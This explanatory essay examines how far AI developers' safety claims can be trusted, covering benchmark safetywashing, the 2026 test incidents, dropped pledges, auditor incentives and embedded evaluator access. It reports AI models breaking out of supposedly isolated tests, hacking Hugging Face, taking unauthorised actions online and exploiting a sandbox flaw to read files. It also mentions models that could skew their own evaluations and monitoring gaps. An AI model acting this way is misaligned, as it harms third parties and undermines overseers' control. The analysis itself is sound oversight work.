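A wide set of tests, published in full, can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety when the model had only become more capable, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

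Suppose, for example, that a benchmark tests honesty with factual questions. A model that knows more will score higher, whether or not it is less willing to deceive. The paper proposes building safety metrics that researchers can separate empirically from general capability.

In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company urged developers to check that each test measures the behaviour they want to prevent, a property known as construct validity. Refusal rates can fail that check. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis.

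Some results for Opus 5.5 do not fit the 2024 pattern. It is more capable than Opus 5 but gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often. The decline is a slight concern about the model, but it is also some evidence that the test measures more than capability, because a score that only tracked capability would have risen.

### When isolated tests reached real systems

Developers make claims about their tests as well as their models. One of the most important is that a test cannot affect anyone outside it. This matters because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to learn the worst it can do, which is acceptable only if the model cannot reach real targets.

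In July 2026 two companies disclosed that their AI models had reached real systems during tests. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment. The models' instructions indicated that they had no internet access, but unlike OpenAI's agents, they had never been isolated.

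On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the isolation did not fail. They had presumably misjudged how the model would use that access.

These incidents do not show that the public versions of these models would attack strangers' computers, because the testers had intentionally turned off the safeguards against hacking in both Anthropic's incidents and the institute's. Anthropic also says its investigation found no evidence that its models coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But it describes the episode as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and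 a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, cited the company's earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the incidents. By 1 September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, and attributed its greater uncertainty to the incidents. Revising the rating was the right response, but it also means that Anthropic had drawn more confidence from its tests and arguments than it was willing to keep after learning how its models had behaved on real systems.

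On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. No court has ruled on these allegations.

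In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also says OpenAI's steps since July include publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards.

Accusers can overstate their evidence too. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes these as cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. If the suit goes to trial, the court may have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew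 at the time, which outsiders can seldom do.

### The pause pledge

A developer's promise is weaker evidence of safety than a finding. A finding can be mistaken, but it concerns something that has already happened, while a promise is evidence about the future only if the company still wants to keep it when doing so becomes expensive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

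*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly explained the change by saying the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

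That argument may be correct, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a pledge to stop was always going to be hardest to keep when rivals were close. Anyone who relied on the pledge in 2024 should have allowed for a fair chance that it would be gone by the time it mattered. Anthropic also revises the rest of the policy often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July, so a buyer or regulator who cites the policy needs to say which version.

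Although Anthropic dropped the pledge, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on risk reports and on their external review. METR's disagreement over the early warning threshold concerned one of those reports. A published argument that outsiders can dispute may be more useful for judging the company than a promise to stop, even though the promise, if kept, would have given more protection.

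Past conduct is better evidence than a promise or the withdrawal of one, particularly when it required the company to sacrifice something. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed the dropped pledge among his reasons for doubting it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which included delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively and supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53. Mowshowitz accepts that these required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act.

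### What candour is worth

Developers supplied much of the evidence against their own claims. Anthropic disclosed its July incidents and then reported less confidence in its models. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, it included an outside tester's observation that the model had exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. The company rated this incident as low severity and could probably have left it out. It also gave METR the access that led to an unwelcome finding about the company's threshold. Honest companies do such things more often than dishonest ones, so each disclosure should somewhat raise an observer's estimate of the company's integrity.

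Frankness about risk is better evidence of a company's character when the disclosure is voluntary. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes frank passages in the filing. The company warns that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that a model able to influence its own evaluation could receive an overly positive result. These warnings matter for anyone reading a system card, but they are weaker evidence of Anthropic's character because securities law penalises companies that hide material risks from investors.

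A company can also disclose an event openly but explain its cause less reliably. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the hacking incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

Companies may have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. METR had negotiated the right to say that evidence had been redacted, so readers at least know that some is missing.

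A developer that publishes ten incidents can look worse than one that publishes none, even if the second has not looked for any. If those who rely on developers' safety claims count every disclosure against the company that made it, they will trust the wrong developers and give every developer a reason to disclose less. According to California, the figure of 80 in its complaint came from OpenAI, and other developers can see how the state used it.

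## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

When developers report their own failures, they choose which ones to report. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that no independent institution would have discovered the hacking incidents of July 2026 if the companies had kept quiet. An outside auditor could in principle find what a company leaves out, but the company usually picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, say they know of no audit market that works differently.

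### Leniency without fraud

An auditor can be lenient without lying. Suppose an evaluator tries 500 times to get past a model's safeguards and succeeds once. She could report a serious flaw, or an isolated failure with a recommended fix, and an expert could defend either description. She also knows that the developer provides 40% of her firm's income and the contract is up for renewal. She may sincerely prefer the milder description, but the same result might have worried her more if she had been hired by a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

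*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, and earlier work by two of them suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests, as Duflo and colleagues summarise it. If that is right, penalties for dishonesty will not solve the problem, because a biased auditor believes her own report.

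Repeat business can make a market lenient even if no auditor is biased in this way. If some honest firms are stricter than others and companies tend to hire the more lenient ones, the strict firms lose clients. After a few years, most audits can be lenient even though no firm has changed its standards. Auditor shopping speeds this up and also distorts the published results, as the example of one pass chosen from three showed.

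Concern for their reputation should make auditors stricter, since an auditor known for missing disasters ought to lose clients. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, did lose its clients, but only after Enron had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying other large accounting firms because they worry about having too few. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

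After Enron, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients, though companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a more thorough reform. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid themselves. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for filing false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the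 most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during 2009 and 2010. The 240 plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, regardless of what they reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, which the study calls back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.

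In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges back-check some of the control plants, where auditors still worked under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, the control auditors reported 7% of readings as over the legal limit, while 59% of back-check readings were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up data to show plants narrowly complying.

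The results for all pollutants together were as follows.

| Readings within the legal limit | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and made reports of compliance much more informative. Assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, 34% of the control readings they reported as compliant were over the limit, compared with 44% of all control readings. In the treatment group, the corresponding figures were 8% and 38%.

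Some audit firms worked for both groups at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at treatment plants. So better firms joining the scheme does not fully explain the improvement. The result also shows that different incentives can counter the effect of auditors' ties to clients, at least when the misreporting is deliberate. The experiment provides less evidence about the sincere bias that concerned Bazerman and his colleagues, which may matter more in AI evaluation, where much of a report is judgement.

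About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, a modest difference. Most of this came from water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was also insignificant. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator rarely closed plants or cut off their power for small violations but often did so for extreme ones.

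A few very dirty control plants account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they argue that the high readings were genuine. The evidence that the reform made auditors more honest is much stronger than the evidence that it made plants cleaner.

The same four economists also tested more frequent government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report on the project, gives preliminary results of doubling inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The economists suggest that inspections had little effect because there were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

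### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues think that the parts depended on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody did back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were not assigned at random. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

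The evidence on the accuracy bonus is better because the bonus started a year later. The pollution levels that treatment auditors reported had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the levels that control auditors reported barely changed. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because something else could have happened to the treatment group at the same time.

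AI audits would be harder to back-check. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second AI evaluator could rerun the first one's tests on the same model and would probably catch skipped tests or misreported results, but the rerun would miss any problem that the tests themselves can't detect.

Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 34 participating audit firms in the second year. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, and probably only a handful can test for any particular danger. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, which seems sensible for audits of AI developers.

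### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic. Elected governments would set the outcomes that regulation must achieve, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent bank transactions, and private regulators would compete to find the best technical ways of achieving them. Governments would check the private regulators' results and license only those that met the required outcomes. Hadfield and Clark think that governments cannot write technical rules for AI quickly enough, and that leaving the rules to industry would let unelected people decide questions of public values.

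Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes a similar system of "independent verification organizations". Participation would be voluntary, and developers that passed would gain some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's summary of an interview with Hadfield and Freedman, *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, suggests that competition between verifiers could create a "race to the top" in safety standards. Several American bills follow this general model. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under these schemes.

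Scholl expects competition to have the opposite effect. Verifiers need clients, and developers want approval quickly and cheaply, so the successful verifier will check only the minimum the government requires. Someone buying a building wants strict fire codes because she does not want it to burn down, but some buyers of AI might welcome light oversight because other people would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies that competed for banks' business before the 2008 financial crisis. He also notes that Fathom's plan leaves out meaningful penalties that a private regulator could impose without giving up the client's fees.

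Evidence from Gujarat supports much of this objection. Auditors there competed on price until the average audit sold for less than it cost to do one properly. But Scholl goes too far when he says that anything beyond the minimum is "bad business". Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

Hadfield and Clark rely on governments to withhold licences from private regulators that fail. That could work for bank fraud, which is common enough that a careless regulator's results would look bad fairly soon. But a verifier that overlooks a model's ability to help build a biological weapon might have a perfect record for years. Under the old system in Gujarat, the threat of losing their certification did not keep auditors honest.

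### Does random assignment remove the incentive to innovate?

One remedy would be to assign verifiers to developers at random. Scholl objects that this "destroys the competitive incentives" that are supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. He is right if verifiers receive the same number of clients and the same fee however good their tests are, because they then have little commercial reason to invent better ones.

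But whoever assigns audits can also reward good work. Gujarat's auditors could not win business from plants in the treatment group by pleasing them, though in the second year those in the most accurate half could earn 50% more than those in the least accurate quarter. A government could also give more assignments to verifiers that found flaws others had missed, so verifiers would compete for the government's approval instead of the companies'.

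The experiment does not show that this would produce new methods. Pollution auditors used standard equipment and procedures, so the bonus rewarded them for using known methods honestly. AI verifiers would have to invent tests for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, and a bonus for agreeing with a back-check could discourage them from using a new test that gave a different result. Research grants or prizes might be a better way to fund new tests.

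### Paying auditors for vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a game theory model to show how a government bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches can fail to produce thorough audits. In the paper's main example, thorough auditing costs one unit more than careless auditing and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while careless auditing never catches one. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to cut corners on safety.

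Suppose the bounty is 1.2 units. Companies facing a thorough auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses one unit, while a careless auditor loses nothing. Over time, auditors learn to be careless and companies keep cutting corners.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor the 1.2 units, then taking the money back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. A thorough auditor whose clients behave safely now makes 0.2 units. A careless auditor makes nothing, because its clients cut corners and the government discovers this and reclaims the payment. Auditors therefore earn more by being thorough, as long as the reward exceeds the extra cost of a thorough audit.

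This helps only when companies respond to thorough auditing. If they would cut corners anyway, a thorough auditor in the example keeps the payment 36% of the time and loses about 0.57 units on average, so it gives up. The government also needs its own way of finding the failures that auditors missed, or it cannot know when to take the money back. That condition is hard to meet if the reason for using private auditors is that the government lacks expertise. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman accept the wider point that private governance cannot do what only government can.

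The model's numbers are assumptions, and its main version has 50 AI companies. The benefits weaken when about ten companies dominate the market, which is closer to frontier AI. Bova et al. also warn that when the risks are low, paying for thorough audits can slow companies that society would prefer to let proceed.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided the main problem with bounties, which is that they reward thorough work only when it finds violations. An auditor in Gujarat could earn the top rate by truthfully reporting that a plant was clean.

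### Liability insurers

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance rather than obtain certification. An insurer has to pay claims when a developer it covers causes harm, so it has a reason to assess the developer's risk carefully. Developers could still shop for the lowest premium, but an insurer that offered low premiums to dangerous developers would eventually lose money.

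For that to work, losses must be frequent enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to pay. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers that are adding AI exclusions to their policies and lack data on how often losses happen and how large they are. It proposes that the federal government prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. This might help a market develop, but insurers would have less reason to worry about catastrophes the government had agreed to pay for.

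*Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, an account of an attempt to start such a business, says frontier developers are poor customers because they are large enough to need little outside insurance and understand the risk much better than an insurer could. A legal requirement would make them buy policies but would not give insurers the developers' knowledge of the risk.

Trout (2024) suggests a mandatory government insurance programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computing used, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Effective compute is easier to measure than safety, but if the fee depended on it alone, two developers who used the same amount would pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards.

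Another proposal, from AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, is to sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Developers whose safety practices scored worse on an index based on independent assessments would pay more. The bonds would therefore still depend on auditors, whom someone would have to choose and pay.

Insurers can have conflicts of interest too. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company writes safety standards and arranges insurance for companies that use AI. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) lists Benjamin Mann of Anthropic among the company's investors. People relying on the company's standards should know about his investment, though it does not show that the standards are lenient. An employee of the company, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, asks whether insurers will reduce harm or merely use legal manoeuvres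 to shield their customers from liability.

Insurance seems most useful for ordinary losses, such as those from bad professional advice, where claims would soon expose a careless insurer. It is a much less convincing replacement for audits of catastrophic risk.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

In late 2026, not all of the main evaluators of frontier models depend on developers for money. Britain's AISI is publicly funded, and METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without pay. SecureBio is a nonprofit, but nonprofits can charge fees, so its status doesn't show who pays for a particular assessment. Accenture presumably charges Anthropic for its embedded evaluators.

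Outsiders often cannot tell whether an evaluator has a policy of refusing developers' money or did one job for free. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give evaluators access to non-public information through individual contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships with developers, and propose standard contract terms to prevent auditor shopping. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are partly proposing rules for their own organisations.

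An auditor that works for free has one less reason to be lenient, but the developer can still decide whom to invite back. METR needed Anthropic's permission to test Opus 5.5 before release, even though it did not need Anthropic's money.

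## Auditors' dependence on company access and on AI tools

Suppose a foundation pays an evaluator's whole salary and an AI developer gives her a desk in its office. She wants to know whether the developer's models have ever tried to sabotage its research. The developer's security team gives her all 400 incidents that its monitoring software flagged in the past six months. She reads every one, finds no sabotage and truthfully reports this. But the software flags only the kinds of behaviour its designers thought to look for. If it has a 50% chance of flagging a serious case, and she has a 90% chance of recognising one that it flags, she has a 45% chance of catching a serious case.

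A reader who hears that an expert went through every incident might assume the review had a 90% chance of catching a flaw. With the 20% prior chance of a flaw and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, that reader would put the chance of a flaw after a clean report at 2.7%, when the evidence supports 13%. The evaluator can make the same mistake about her own work if she forgets how the company's software narrowed what she read.

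### How an honest auditor comes to trust too much

Until recently, outsiders often saw much less than this evaluator does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says they often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the developer was about to release. Apollo, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The tests also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers all of its own use of a model. Apollo concluded in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but its argument about final checkpoints is still sound.

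An auditor can also run out of time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was not able to test the final configuration properly. Although the institute had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, readers had to rely on OpenAI's claims about the version released to the public.

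When auditors cannot check a claim, they may accept an attestation, a company's formal statement that the claim is true. They have to accept some, since nobody can verify every fact about a company with thousands of computers and constantly changing models. An attestation is also better evidence than a casual remark, because a company that signs a false one has more to lose. But an auditor who accepts 30 attestations may no longer distinguish clearly between what she saw and what the company told her when she later writes a summary.

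Access also depends on companies' goodwill. METR is funded by donations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies have given it access and free tokens to run their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. An evaluator who worries about losing these benefits may soften a finding or unknowingly give the company the benefit of the doubt.

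METR's record gives some reason to think it resists this pressure. It disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold and still got access for its November study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR (2026) also published the original and updated versions of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its assessment changed. But one evaluator's record can't show how a smaller or less famous one would behave.

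The last danger is that auditors come to share the staff's assumptions. The Indian Express reports that some of METR's November evidence came from informal Slack polls and interviews, in which employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks. They estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%. The tools in that trial were far weaker than Anthropic's models in late 2026, so the slowdown itself may have little bearing on Anthropic, but the trial shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them. METR also had benchmark scores and other internal data, so its estimate does not depend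 on the polls alone.

Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, the team concluded that it was happening, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The simplest explanation is that METR saw good evidence and changed its mind, but evaluators who had absorbed the staff's views would also agree with them. Outsiders who can't see the evidence cannot easily tell which happened.

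### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding auditors in a company is supposed to reduce the company's control over what they see. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

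Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best one to compare with METR's at Anthropic because Apollo has described its terms in some detail. The sources for METR's terms are CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The sources for Apollo's terms are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

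| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material for four agreed claims, covering specific models and periods |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
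| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo publishes two reports with its own conclusions |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

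The most important difference is who decides where to look. If METR's team at Anthropic finds something odd in one model's records, it can presumably follow it into another team's files, as an employee could. Apollo and OpenAI agreed in advance on the claims to assess, such as that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo could easily miss a problem outside those claims or in a model that the agreement leaves out. OpenAI promised not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable, but Apollo may find that promise hard to check, since it would have to know what the withheld material contained.

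Anthropic's terms also limit outside scrutiny. The company withholds model architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports, however, that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team must also keep its work from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects secrets, but those colleagues would otherwise be well placed to notice if the team had become too sympathetic to Anthropic.

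Anthropic does not give every evaluator these rights. CNA describes three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is called an independent evaluator, as METR is, but it is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

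Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that bank examinations have teams, rotating staff and decades of established practice behind them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents, and he calls audits of this kind "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would still rather have the six than not. Banks also cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers.

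OpenAI's three other agreements differ from Apollo's and from one another. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and examine intermediate versions of the model and its training records. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can work only with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

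Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its work at OpenAI is closer to consultancy than to an audit. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire could still do excellent work for OpenAI's researchers and leave the public with little basis for judging OpenAI.

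### What an employee tells an auditor

An evaluator can learn from staff interviews which documents to ask for. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in the summer. Apollo cannot publish this unless it verifies the claim independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

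Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer might be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and publishing an error would harm both OpenAI and Apollo. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over some of the evidence it did not select. An employee's criticism could appear in Apollo's report as the company's own statement, perhaps in milder words.

OpenAI also influences which conversations take place. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This rule would probably deter an engineer who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

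METR had asked for more on 14 October, a day before Anthropic's announcement, when it proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Its proposed alignment assessments are meant to establish the worst outcomes that a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. For independent experiments, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with METR was "less expansive" than this proposal.

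### Altman's pledge and the minimum conditions

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November agreements were much narrower. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what employees were worried about. She asked NPR's audience to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

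Three former OpenAI safety employees agree with her. After OpenAI dismissed them, they said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Dismissed employees may have a grievance, but the main point doesn't depend on Korbak's word, because Apollo's published terms give it less access than an employee has.

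OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for assessing safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

OpenAI can fairly reply that the field has no settled standard, but it did have a published one to aim at. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed by 18 September, asks companies to give evaluators access equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. It also asks for candid one-on-one conversations with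 staff, direct communication with company boards, and redactions that are time-limited and confined to critical interests such as security and privacy. Evaluators would be protected against retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. The requests have no legal force, and the signatories say much more work is needed.

By the letter's standards, OpenAI does well in using several organisations with different expertise, but badly on access and private conversations. Redacting "confidential" information could also remove much more than the letter would allow to protect critical interests, although Apollo's right to explain the redactions is close to the transparency the signatories want. Anthropic comes much closer to the letter's standards on access, but its exclusion of model architecture seems to go beyond the letter's exceptions, and so far METR is the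 only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access.

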